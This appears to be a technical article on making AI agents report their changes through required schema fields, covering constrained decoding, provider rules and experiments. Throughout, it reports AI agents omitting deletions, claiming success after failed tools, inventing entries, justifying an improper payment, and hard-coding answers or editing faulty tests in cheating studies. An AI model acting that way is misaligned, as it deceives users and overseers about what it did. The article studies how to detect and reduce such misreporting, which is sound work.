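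The stated reason for a change is the hardest part to check, because a log can confirm that the agent deleted three files but not why. Reasons are still worth including, since a user who reads "contents not compared" knows which deletions to look into. But an agent can use a reason to make a bad decision sound authorised, as Gemma did when it cited "the documentation" for an improper payment. Terraform gives reasons only for replacements and deletions, and takes them from a fixed list that includes "requested". A developer could add a similar list to record whether the user had asked for the change.

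The schema doesn't contain the rules for hard cases, so a form that lists the 40 moves under "created" would still be valid. The developer has to give the agent those rules in its instructions or in the text descriptions that JSON Schema allows for each field.

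## How is a model made to fill in the fields?

A schema has no effect until the developer gives it to the model or to the software that runs it. There are four common ways to do this, listed from loosest to strictest.

| Method | What goes in | What happens on a violation | What the user sees when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template in the prompt | A description of the form | Nothing | A report with a field missing, or plain prose |
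| Validation and retry | A schema, which software applies to the finished text | The software returns the error and asks again | An error after the last retry |
| Final tool call | A tool whose arguments are the fields | The tool returns an error and the agent calls it again | An error, or no report at all |
| Constrained decoding | A schema, which software applies at every step of writing | The software blocks it before it appears | A refusal, or a report that stops halfway |

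### A template in the prompt

The developer writes something like "End by listing what you created, modified, deleted and sent", perhaps with an example. The BMad "File List" and the Hermes instructions for subagents both work this way.

Capable models mostly follow a schema when prompted to. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn customers' orders into JSON. With only a prompt, GPT-OSS 120B matched the schema every time, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B matched it 68.7% of the time. Even occasional failures are a problem for software that has to read thousands of reports. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that the company trained a model to follow complicated schemas and reached 93% on its own benchmark. OpenAI judged that too unreliable and added constrained decoding to reach 100%.

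When the agent skips a field, nothing indicates that it is missing. If the invoice agent left out the "deleted" heading, the user would see a tidy report with three headings and might not realize there should be a fourth. A carelessly written program might treat the missing heading as an empty list.

Some providers offer a setting that asks for JSON without specifying a schema. OpenAI's version, JSON mode, makes the model produce text that a program can parse, but doesn't control which fields appear. Google Cloud's *Structured output* describes Google's version as only "a strong hint", with a small risk of malformed JSON.

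### Validation and retry

One method is to let the model write freely and then have a program check the result against the schema. Google Cloud recommends this when a developer can't define the schema in advance, and OpenAI recommends it for models that support only JSON mode.

*Structured output retries exhausted*, from Narrative, whose platform runs agents, documents one version of validating and retrying. When a final answer fails validation, the platform sends it back to the model with the validator's explanation. The model gets 10 retries and must generate the full answer each time. If all 11 attempts fail, the run ends with the error AgentLoopStructuredOutputRetriesExhausted.

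The validator checks only the report's form. If the "deleted" field is missing, the quickest fix is to add an empty list, which will pass whether or not the agent deleted anything. A developer could reduce this risk by adding an instruction to the error message, such as "check your tool calls before you answer".

### A final tool call

An agent already acts by calling tools, so the developer can add one that only receives the report. *Structured Output*, the software company Docker's documentation for its program that runs agents, calls this "tool" mode. The agent works as usual and finishes by calling a tool named `__structured_output__`, whose arguments are the fields of the schema. If the arguments don't match the schema, the agent gets a detailed error and can try again. If the agent answers in prose, the software reminds it up to twice to use the tool, then ends the run with the error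 `structured_output_failed`.

Docker's default is "native" mode, which passes the schema to the model's provider to enforce. The setting that requires an exact match is off by default, and without it the model may add fields or vary the format slightly. Docker also warns that an agent in native mode typically can't use other tools. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) discusses a case that shows why. The schema blocked the angle bracket that begins a Qwen model's tool call, so the model couldn't call any tools. Google's Gemini 3 models and Anthropic's Claude models, however, can combine a schema with tools.

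In tool mode, Docker requires only the main agent to fill in the form. Skills (packaged instructions for a particular job) that run in a separate sub-session are exempt and return plain text to the main agent, so the report can omit changes they made, as it can with a Hermes subagent.

The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, works much like Docker's tool mode. It adds a tool called StructuredOutput, and when the report doesn't match the schema, the agent receives an error and calls the tool again. The rejected attempts stay in the message stream, so a reviewer can see whether an entry disappeared between drafts. Anthropic suggests hiding these calls when displaying the agent's steps, which is reasonable for users but would be a mistake in an execution log.

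If the agent reaches the retry limit, the developer receives a result labelled `error_max_structured_output_retries`, according to Anthropic's *Get structured output from agents*. But a run labelled "success" can also lack structured output, either because the model refused or because no output could satisfy the schema, for instance if a text field's minimum length exceeds its maximum. Anthropic tells developers to treat such a run as a failure. In versions of its software before 2.1.205, the agent ignored an invalid schema and replied in prose, without producing an error.

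A failed report doesn't undo the agent's work. For a different error, in which a message is too long for the software to receive, Anthropic warns that changes already made stay in place and that the agent may still be making more. The user should therefore see a notice that the report is missing and a link to the execution log, not empty lists, which would be the worst response.

### Constrained decoding

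A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, often at random according to those probabilities.

Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before that choice. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which tokens may come next. In OpenAI's example, the schema describes an object with a single field called "value". The text can start with an opening brace, but another one after `{"val` would break the schema. The software therefore has to recalculate the permitted tokens after each token.

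Let p(v) be the probability that the model gives to token v, and let A be the set of permitted tokens. The software sets the probability of every token outside A to zero. What remains adds up to

Z = the sum of p(w) over all tokens w in A

which is less than 1 if the software has blocked any token that the model might have chosen. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 again:

q(v) = p(v) ÷ Z if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise

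In practice, the software usually sets the scores of blocked tokens to minus infinity before converting the scores to probabilities, so those tokens still get a probability of zero. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives this method as the formal definition.

Suppose the change report has a field that asks whether the agent deleted anything. The model would answer "unknown", "none" or "some", but the schema permits only the last two. If each answer is a single token, then Z = 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and the probabilities change as follows:

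| Answer | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.60 | 0 |
| none | 0.30 | 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 |
| some | 0.10 | 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25 |

"None" was three times as likely as "some" before masking and still is, so the mask has added no information about deletions. But the software will now fill in "none" three times out of four, or every time if it always picks the most likely token. The finished JSON doesn't show that the model favoured "unknown".

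These numbers are made up, and real ones would depend on the prompt. For example, Anthropic automatically adds a description of the format to the prompt. With the permitted answers listed there, a model would probably assign "unknown" a probability below 0.60, but the description wouldn't give it any more information about the deletions.

### When masking helps and when it misleads

Masking can also make a correct answer more likely. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking never lowers the chance of a correct answer, provided that the schema permits that answer and that the prompt, the expected format and the model's prior reasoning stay the same. This follows from the formula. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and masking divides each of these by a Z of at most 1, so the product cannot fall.

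Suppose the invoice agent deleted three files, so the true answer is "some". Masking raises the probability of "some" from 0.10 to 0.25, as the proof predicts, but it also raises the probability of the false answer "none" from 0.30 to 0.75. The theorem is only about correct answers, so "unknown" and "none" count as equally wrong. But "unknown" gives the user a reason to check, whereas "none" gives them a reason not to. And if the agent has no way of finding out, "unknown" is the honest answer and the schema has excluded it. Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover that case.

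Masking can distort the odds further when an answer takes more than one token, because the software filters one token at a time. Suppose the model gives "not checked" a probability of 0.60, "none" 0.10 and "some" 0.30, and the schema permits only "none" and "some". If we removed "not checked" and rescaled, "none" would get 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. But if "not checked" and "none" both start with the token "no", that token has a probability of 0.70, and the software can't block it because it might lead to "none". Once the model has written "no", the only answer it can complete is "none". So "none" ends up with a probability of 0.70, although it was the model's least likely answer.

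Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call this behaviour myopic. Rescaling over complete answers would avoid it, but exact rescaling is impractical for long outputs, so researchers have developed approximations. For a short list of fixed values, adding "not checked" to the list is an easier remedy.

An agent that never reports "unknown" may therefore have no way to do so. *Repair, Not Improvement* makes the general point that masked answers are absent because of the decoder. To learn whether a model will report uncertainty, a developer has to allow "unknown" as an answer and see whether the model uses it.

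### How constrained reports still fail

The guarantee doesn't hold when a model refuses for safety reasons or when a report reaches the limit on output length. OpenAI returns a refusal in a separate field, and Anthropic marks the response with the stop reason "refusal". A report that reaches the length limit stops in the middle, which is a particular risk for an agent that has to list hundreds of changes. Developers need to check for both, since Anthropic returns a refusal with the same status code as an ordinary answer.

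Claude may also capitalise a fixed value differently from the schema, so a program that looks for "Not checked" should accept "Not Checked" too. Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. The "reason" field in the basic schema above should be safe if its description asks for a short explanation.

A developer can combine constrained decoding with a final tool call. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that constrains a tool's arguments as the model writes them. This combination probably suits a change report best, because the agent can use its other tools until it is ready to report and then has to supply every field.

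### Which fields do the providers require?

The three largest providers have different rules for constrained output:

| Provider | Must every field be required? | How to allow for a missing value | Minimum list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Permit null | Any, except on fine-tuned models |
| Anthropic | No, but a request can have at most 24 optional fields | Make the field optional or permit null | 0 or 1 only |
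| Google | No, fields are optional by default | Make the field optional or permit null | Any |

OpenAI's rule that every field is required happens to suit change reports, because the agent can't skip "deleted" and has to write null if it has nothing to report. Anthropic allows optional fields but advises developers to use few, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar.

In an example from Google Cloud, a model turns a paragraph about the week's weather into JSON. The paragraph doesn't give Tuesday's wind speed or Monday's humidity. The sample answer gives the wind speed as null, because that field is required but may be null, and leaves out the humidity, because that field is optional. In a change report, null is better because it shows that the agent got to the field and had no value for it.

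Google Cloud says that permitting null helps to reduce invented values. If a field is required and the prompt contains too little information, the model answers mainly from its training data. Training data can't tell it which files it deleted from the shared drive, so it would be guessing. (How often models do this is a question for the experiments on required fields.)

OpenAI and Anthropic reject a schema with an error if it contains a rule they don't support, while Google Cloud ignores the rule. A developer using Google Cloud could therefore believe that a rule was in force when it wasn't, so the finished report is worth validating as well.

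### Valid is not the same as true

Even a schema that works perfectly checks only the shape of a report. All of the following entries would pass, although each is false or incomplete for the invoice task:

| What the schema can guarantee | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The "deleted" field is present | The list is empty |
| The count is a whole number | It says 2 when the agent deleted 3 |
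| The action is on a fixed list | It says "move to trash" for a permanent deletion |
| The identifier looks like an invoice's file name | INV-9999.pdf never existed |

No schema can guarantee that the list is complete or that the items in it exist.

Experiments on other tasks show that output can be valid and still mostly wrong. In the study of ordering agents, constrained output raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of valid JSON from 68.7% to 100%, but only 36.0% of its orders were right. Gemma-2-2B also produced 100% valid JSON, but only 2.0% of its orders were right. GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest model in the study, got 81.3% right with the schema and 83.0% without it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models extract information, finds that nearly all of them can write valid JSON, yet the best got only 83.0% of values right from text and 23.7% from audio.

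*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures separately how a schema affects the validity and the accuracy of tool calls. The Llama and Mistral models it tested already wrote valid calls every time, and adding a schema did not improve their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised validity by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of calls with the right function and arguments rose by only 5.5 points. Many of the calls that the schema made valid evidently still had the wrong function or arguments.

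None of these figures predicts the error rate of a change report. In most of these tasks the answer is in the model's input, whereas an agent may have to reconstruct what it did over hundreds of steps. But an agent can look things up, and current models are much stronger than Gemma-2-2B. A 100% validity rate for change reports would show only that the software works. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) notes that valid output can still omit items or include unsupported claims, and recommends reporting validity and correctness as separate figures.

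### Empty lists and minimum lengths

An empty list satisfies a "required" rule. A developer can rule out empty lists by setting a minimum length of 1 (`"minItems": 1` in JSON Schema), but then an agent that deleted nothing can't say so. Under constrained decoding, the software blocks the list's closing bracket until the agent has written an entry. The agent might write "none" as the file name, which a human reader would understand but a program would count as a deletion. It might also name a file it never touched.

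A better design asks for the status first and requires entries only if there is something to list:

```json
"deleted": {
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["some"] },
        "items":  { "type": "array", "minItems": 1,
                    "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/entry" } }
      },
      "required": ["status", "items"],
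      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["none", "unknown"] }
      },
      "required": ["status"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

The keyword `anyOf` requires the field to match at least one of the two forms. An agent that answers "some" has to give at least one entry, and an agent that answers "none" or "unknown" can't give any. All three providers support `anyOf`, though Anthropic limits a request to 16 fields with such alternatives. A report with five would stay well within that limit.

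In this version, an agent that remembers two deletions but suspects a third still has to choose between "some", which suggests a complete list, and "unknown", which doesn't let it list the two it remembers. Adding a "partial" status to the first form would solve that.

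## Do required fields bring omitted changes to light?

A required field helps the reader only if the agent enters a true change that its prose would have left out. Researchers could measure this by giving agents tasks, asking for both prose and a form, and comparing the two with a state diff. Let C be the changes the agent made, P the changes its prose mentions and F the changes its form lists. The form's contribution is then

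recovery = (changes in C and F but not in P) ÷ (changes in C but not in P)

In the invoice task, the two-line summary leaves out six changes: the new folder, the index sheet, the sharing setting and the three deletions. A form that listed only the deletions would recover three of the six.

A limited search of recent preprints found no such trial of a form with fields for items created, modified, deleted and sent. The closest work is a study protocol, *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), which proposes to test whether coding tools tell the user about every outside library they add to a program. Only some runs will include an instruction to list new libraries in the reply. Software will find the added libraries in the code, and the score will be the share of them that the reply names. The researchers predict that tools will leave some out even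 when instructed to list them all. The same design would work for testing whether tools report the files they delete.

Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence has to come from experiments on failed tools, missing results and debugging sessions.

### Four required fields after a failed tool call

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether required fields stop models from claiming success after a tool has failed. Each of their 100 tasks gives the model a user's request and the record of a tool call that failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program crashed. The model only writes the reply and doesn't choose or retry tools, so the experiment isolates reporting from the rest of the agent's work.

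The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The baseline asked for an accurate and helpful response. A transparency instruction also banned unsupported claims and told the model to disclose the limitation and suggest a next step. The most structured version required four fields: STATUS, EVIDENCE, LIMITATION and NEXT ACTION. Six models answered every task twice under each set of instructions, producing 3,600 replies. The table gives the share of replies that claimed a success the evidence didn't support.

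| Model | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| **All six** | **22.8%** | **9.3%** | **0.8%** |

Each column covers 1,200 replies, so the number of false claims fell from 273 to 111 and then to 10. Invented details, such as the contents of a file the model never received, fell from 28.3% of replies to 14.3% and then to 0.8%. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the models didn't achieve these drops by refusing to help.

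For some models, the plain instruction produced nearly all of the improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 34.0% to 3.0% without any fields, and adding fields did not improve Llama 3.1 8B's result further. About three quarters of the additional improvement from fields came from Nemotron and Ministral, which often claimed success despite the instruction. Required fields may be most useful for models that follow general instructions poorly.

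The fields themselves may not have made the difference. The four-field version also changed the wording and put explicit constraints on the model's decisions, and Zhu and colleagues say that separating these effects would take further experiments. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram later tried a version of the template on four open-weight models (*The Agent Knew*, 2026). They found that its effect differed by model, and that one model reported less honestly than before.

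The baseline errors also came from unusual situations. In four fifths of the tasks, the user put some kind of pressure on the model, for example by insisting on a definite choice or asking it to conceal the failure. Among the three models tested first, the forced-choice tasks had a false-success rate of 85.0% at baseline. They made up a fifth of the tasks but about 60% of the false claims. When the user was neutral, the rate was already near zero. In the invoice example, the agent left out the deletions even though the finance user put no pressure on it, so this experiment provides little evidence about omissions of that kind.

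Another limit is that a tool failed in every task, so there was always something to report in the LIMITATION field. A model that wrote "I could not verify this" every time would have scored well, even if it would have written the same thing after a tool had worked. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they need matching tasks with working tools. A trial of change reports would likewise need tasks in which the agent deletes nothing, to test whether it leaves the list of deletions empty.

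The failure was also directly visible to the model when it wrote its reply, and most tasks had only one step, so the experiment doesn't cover changes that an agent has lost track of. Finally, the people scoring the replies could have recognised the four-field version by its layout, and the researchers don't report how often two scorers agreed.

The EVIDENCE field is still worth borrowing. Yang and colleagues recommend something similar for coding agents, based on the false reports they collected. In one case, an agent tested a plugin's startup in isolation with a simulated client, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. They suggest that a faithful report would have described that narrow test and its result. They haven't tested whether such reports change users' decisions.

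### A required place for unfinished work

*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) covers a case that is easier to overlook. In each test log, an agent runs a narrow query and gets results, then starts a broader query that never returns any. The user then asks a question that only the broader query can answer. The invoice agent would face the same situation if it had searched one folder for unpaid invoices, started a search of the whole drive that returned nothing, and then been asked how many the company had. An honest agent would say that it doesn't have the answer yet, while a misleading one would give the folder's figure as the company's total.

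Rocchia gave the logs to OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and asked it to answer the user and then append a JSON record. One schema had a list of findings and a "residue" section, in which the model had to list what remained open or declare that nothing did. A much shorter placebo schema had only the findings. The instructions didn't mention missing data or honesty. Each of the 100 logs also had a twin in which the broader query did return its results.

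| What the record contained | Schema with residue section | Findings only |
|---|---|---|
| Query never returned: record states this | 29 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Query returned: record claims missing data | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Query never returned: record declares nothing open | 71 of 100 | No such field |
| Query returned: record declares nothing open | 99 of 100 | No such field |

The difference between 29 and 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The residue schema did better in 24 logs, and the placebo did better in none. If the two schemas were equally good, each of those 24 logs would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of all 24 favoring the same schema would be 2 × (1/2)²⁴, or about 1 in 8 million. A second run two days later gave 30 and 6.

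But in most of the logs where the query was still pending, the model wrote that nothing was open. It wrote this 170 times across both kinds of log, and 71 of those statements (42%) were false. All the records were valid JSON that matched the schema, and 69 of the 71 false statements also passed the extra rule checks in the software the schema was written for. Anyone who used these statements to decide which answers to double-check would have skipped most of the answers that needed it.

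The model was apparently able to detect the missing data. Before the experiment, Rocchia asked it directly whether any tool call had left missing or unreturned data, and it answered yes for all 110 logs. All of those logs had a missing result, so a model that always answered yes would have scored the same. Still, the direct question named tool calls and missing data, while the residue section covered anything that might be unresolved, which suggests that a precise question works better than a general one. If precision explains the difference, a "deleted" field should get better answers than an "other" field, and a description such as "list every file for which you called the delete tool" should improve them further.

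#### The record matched the prose

In a second phase, Rocchia compared each record with the answer that came before it. In 70 of the 100 pending logs, neither the answer nor the record mentioned the missing result. In the other 30, both did. Recovery, as measured at the start of this section, was therefore zero, because the record never mentioned a missing result that the answer had left out.

The schema might have improved some of the answers as well as the records. In 13 of the 24 logs where the residue schema did better than the placebo this time, the placebo answer had left out the problem. Overall, though, the schemas had little effect on the prose:

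| Request | Answer omits the missing result | Mentions it but answers anyway | Says the question can't be answered yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Findings only | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| Residue section | 70 | 26 | 4 |

One sentence about honesty got the missing result mentioned far more often than an 8,542-character schema did. Most of those answers still relied on the old data, however. Rocchia's planned comparison covered only the last column, where the difference was not significant. A human checker then agreed with only 11 of 15 verdicts by the judging model in that category, below the standard set in advance, so Rocchia claims neither an effect nor its absence. The checker and the model agreed in 46 of 48 cases on whether an answer mentioned the problem at all, and the zero-recovery result depends on that distinction.

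These results come from one model at a low reasoning setting, one scenario and synthetic logs. The placebo schema was about a ninth as long as the full one, so the residue section may not explain the whole difference. Rocchia developed the review tool that uses the residue schema, declares this as a conflict of interest, and was the only human rater. The conflict is less worrying because the 0 of 70 result is unfavorable to the tool, although that result comes from an exploratory comparison that wasn't part of the original plan.

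The model wrote its answer and then its JSON record in a single response, so the record may have just restated what the model had told the user. If so, developers who ask for a prose summary followed by a change report are using the worse order. An agent that fills in the form in a separate step, with its tool calls in view, might do better, but Rocchia didn't test that.

### How much a structured summary adds

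Results are more encouraging when a model writes the summary separately. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much a reader can learn from a coding agent's reports. Their method, CTXGAP, works as follows:

1. An agent works on a real software issue in four stages: it investigates, writes a fix, runs tests and assesses the remaining risk. It reports to the user after each stage.
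2. A language model extracts facts from the full record of the session and turns them into questions with reference answers.
3. A model answers the questions from the agent's reports alone, and separately from the full record, which includes tool results and the agent's reasoning.
4. A judging model gives each answer full, half or no credit.

The result is the difference between two accuracy scores:

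gap = accuracy with the full record − accuracy with the reports

Over 37 tasks and 4,799 questions, the reader scored 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with the reports, a gap of 40.7 percentage points. The agents scored 93.6% on the same questions, so they could give the information on request but hadn't put it in their reports. The gap was still 34.8 points at the end of the 30 tasks where the agent had fixed the issue.

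Only some of these facts are state changes, while others concern failures, decisions, assumptions and risks. One example falls in between. An agent working on pytest, a testing program, wanted to compare its fix with the original code, so it backed up its edited files and restored the old versions. The command crashed before any tests ran. The agent put its work back and repeated the comparison successfully, but left the failed attempt out of its reports. A net account would also omit it, because the files ended up as they were before the attempt.

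#### A mention is often not enough

Two annotators examined 195 of the facts that the reader had failed to recover from the reports. One estimated that 55% of the missing information concerned something the report mentioned without enough detail, and that the report never mentioned another 42%. The other annotator's estimates were 59% and 34%. In one session, the agent's report referred to a test with a fake version of psql, a database program. The agent had created two scripts with different jobs, and the reader couldn't name either one.

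In a test directly relevant to generic entries, Xu and colleagues added another brief mention of each of 99 such half-reported facts to the reports. Accuracy didn't improve (−0.2 points, 95% interval −2.7 to 2.5). When they instead added evidence from the tool calls, accuracy was 18.9 points higher than with the mention. Some of that gain is artificial, because the researchers selected the evidence knowing the reference answers, and it sometimes repeated the answers' wording. Without the 11 cases of heavy overlap, the gain was 13.8 points.

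A tally of omissions would count an entry such as "test scripts created" as disclosure, even though the reader would learn very little from it. The basic schema includes identifier and location fields to prevent this, but they only work if the agent fills them in properly.

#### Four kinds of added summary

Xu and colleagues then kept the original reports and added a summary written by a model that could see the whole session. A natural summary described current progress, a structured summary followed a fixed schema, and a targeted summary concentrated on the kinds of information that reports usually lack. A shorter version of the targeted summary had the same length budget as the natural one. The most useful measure here covers only facts that were missing from the reports and that a reader couldn't infer from them. It is close to the recovery measure above but covers more than changes.

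| Added to the reports | Median length (characters) | Recovery of facts that could not be inferred | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | .017 | .512 |
| Natural summary | 1,573 | .031 | .518 |
| Structured summary | 3,184 | .281 | .597 |
| Short targeted summary | About 1,460 | .110 | .564 |
| Full targeted summary | About 5,690 | .602 | .686 |

Asking for another ordinary summary recovered almost none of the missing facts, even though the model could see everything the agent had done. The model evidently chose much the same material the agent had already reported. The structured summary recovered over a quarter of the missing facts. This difference is the best available evidence that fixed headings can bring out information that free prose leaves out.

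But the structured summary was also twice as long as the natural one, and the researchers didn't test a natural summary of that length. Their targeted summaries suggest that both content and length matter. On the checkpoints where both were available, the short targeted summary beat the natural one by 7.7 points with slightly less text, so choosing the right topics helped. The full targeted summary did far better than the short one, so much of the benefit also depended on length.

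In a stricter comparison that held the total length of the reports constant, a model rewrote them in full instead of adding a summary. The rewrites were either natural or targeted at the usual gaps. The original reports scored 67.2%, the natural rewrites 75.5% and the targeted ones 75.7%. Targeting had no detectable advantage (a difference of 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 1.8). The model had the full session record for both kinds of rewrite, so the gain of about eight points reflects that as well as better writing.

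If the agent has to fit its list of deletions into the same 200 words as the rest of its report, it will have to cut something, perhaps the test results. This is a reason to give the form its own space, where it can be as long as the number of changes requires. Grouping the changes keeps the form readable when the agent has moved 40 files.

#### Choosing fields from past omissions

The targeted summaries also offer a method for deciding which fields a form should have. Xu and colleagues studied 46 tasks to see what the reports left out, and gave each category of information a score:

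score = (category's share of the gap) × (share of its missing facts that a reader couldn't infer)

They took the highest-scoring categories until these covered at least 70% of the gap. The selected categories were failures, facts, progress and the state of the environment. They then tested the summaries on 30 other tasks, so the choice of categories didn't depend on the test questions.

A developer could do the same with changes by comparing old prose reports with state diffs. Suppose sharing settings made up 30% of the changes missing from past reports, and a reader could have guessed only a tenth of these. They would score 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. If new folders made up 40%, but a reader could have inferred three quarters of them from the rest of the report, they would score 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Sharing settings would then deserve their own field ahead of new folders, although reports omitted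 new folders more often.

In CTXGAP, a single language model, HY4-preview, extracted the facts, wrote the questions, answered them and did most of the grading. When the researchers rebuilt the entire process with a DeepSeek model, the gap was 39.8 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on HY4-preview. They haven't tested whether human supervisors make better decisions with the longer summaries. The scoring also credits recovered facts but doesn't directly penalize false statements that no question covers, so a structured summary could have recovered 28% of the missing facts and invented others.

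### Reporting in a separate step

Rocchia's record revealed nothing that the prose had omitted, while the structured summaries in CTXGAP revealed a good deal. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify timing as the cause, but other work also points towards asking for the report separately. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that coding agents admitted all 55 of their cheats when asked for a final report afterwards, whereas two of the models had mentioned none of their 52 cheats unprompted.

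OpenAI has gone further and trained models to report on themselves. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues introduced "confessions", in which the model answers the user and then writes a separate account of its conduct. During training, the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, so the model can admit to a shortcut and keep whatever it earned for the answer. A single reward for the whole response could penalise that admission. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the confessions had a low rate of false negatives, meaning the models seldom failed to report misbehaviour.

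In related work, one group trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models also became more likely to admit hidden goals in adversarial tests. *Split Personality Training* trains honest reporting into a small set of additional weights, which are switched off while the main model works. This training therefore can't affect how the model does its tasks, whereas confession training changes the weights the model uses for them.

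Most developers who want a change report can request it at the same point as a confession, but they can't train the model with the confession's reward. Confessions also cover only misconduct, and many side effects aren't misconduct in the agent's view. An agent that believes it removed three harmless duplicates could honestly report no wrongdoing and leave out the deletions. Those deletions would still belong in a "deleted" field, whether or not the agent thought they were wrong.

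Another option is to let the agent report problems while it is still working. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested eight models on programming problems with faulty tests, which can lead agents to hard-code the expected answers or edit the tests. In some runs, agents had an optional tool for sending a structured report of the fault to an independent authority. Agents cheated in 23.6% of runs without the tool and 15.0% with it. Adding a written policy against cheating to the tool reduced the rate to 5.3%.

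The reports also raised the share of runs in which the fault came to light by 10.1 percentage points, compared with monitoring the agent's visible reasoning and code comments alone. Agents that reported a fault hardly ever cheated as well. These faults blocked the agent's task, which gave it a reason to report them that it wouldn't have for a deleted duplicate. A developer could still adapt the idea by having the agent add each change to the form as soon as it makes it. The entry would then exist even if the agent had lost track of the deletion by the end of the task.

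### What happens when people fill in forms

The way an organisation asks people for reports also affects how complete and accurate those reports are. Carr, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting*, had 24 people report two fictional crimes, one through an online form modelled on Canada's existing one and the other through a chatbot. The chatbot, which produced more complete reports, combined free text with a list of required items. It let people describe the incident in their own words, then asked about any missing items one at a time. The form began with multiple-choice questions and ended with a free description. Earlier research that Carr and colleagues review found that specific categories produced the most effective reports, while general menus often confused people. It also found that tailored follow-up questions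 can make reports more complete but less accurate, presumably because some people would rather give a doubtful answer than none.

Software could question an agent in the same way. After the agent wrote its summary, the software would ask a narrow question about each required field the summary hadn't covered, such as "Which files did you delete, and which tool calls show this?" The same risk applies, since the agent may give a doubtful answer rather than none.

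## When do required fields draw empty, generic or invented entries?

An agent that has to fill in a field can fill it in badly in three ways. A false empty entry reports no changes of a kind when there were some. A generic entry is too vague to identify the item, and an invented entry describes a change that never happened. In the invoice task they might look like this:

| Bad entry | Example | What it costs the reader |
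|---|---|---|
| False empty | "deleted" is an empty list, although three files are gone | The reader has no reason to look |
| Generic | "deleted" contains "some duplicate files removed" | The reader knows that something is gone but has to search the log to find out what |
| Invented | "sent" lists an email to the finance lead that the agent never sent | The reader thinks the finance lead knows, so nobody tells them |

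The generic entry is probably the least harmful, since it still triggers any alert that responds to deletions. The false empty entry is the hardest to discover because it gives the reader nothing to look for, whereas a reader can search for an invented email and fail to find it. A list that names only two of the three deletions is a milder version of the same fault, but it may be even more convincing because it makes the agent look careful.

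### One question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested whether the format of an answer can make a model invent things. Each model received a social media post with its engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. It then had to describe how people were reacting. Nothing in the input shows what anyone wrote, so any definite answer is an invention. Usman kept the post and the question the same and varied only the format:

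- two to four sentences of prose
- JSON in which every field accepted an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or null
- JSON with required fields and no escape value: a sentiment from a fixed list, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a representative quotation

A program scored the JSON by checking whether the fields held definite values. A language model judged the prose, and a second judge from another model family agreed with it 93% of the time (kappa 0.61). The table shows how often each model invented a reaction, ordered from least to most often in prose. Each figure covers 40 runs, except the two JSON figures for Opus, which cover 53 each.

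| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON without escape value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
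| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the form had no escape value, ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction every time. One of them, GPT-5.5, did so in all 40 of these forms, but in only one of its 40 prose answers and in none of its forms with an escape value. It could evidently detect that the replies were missing.

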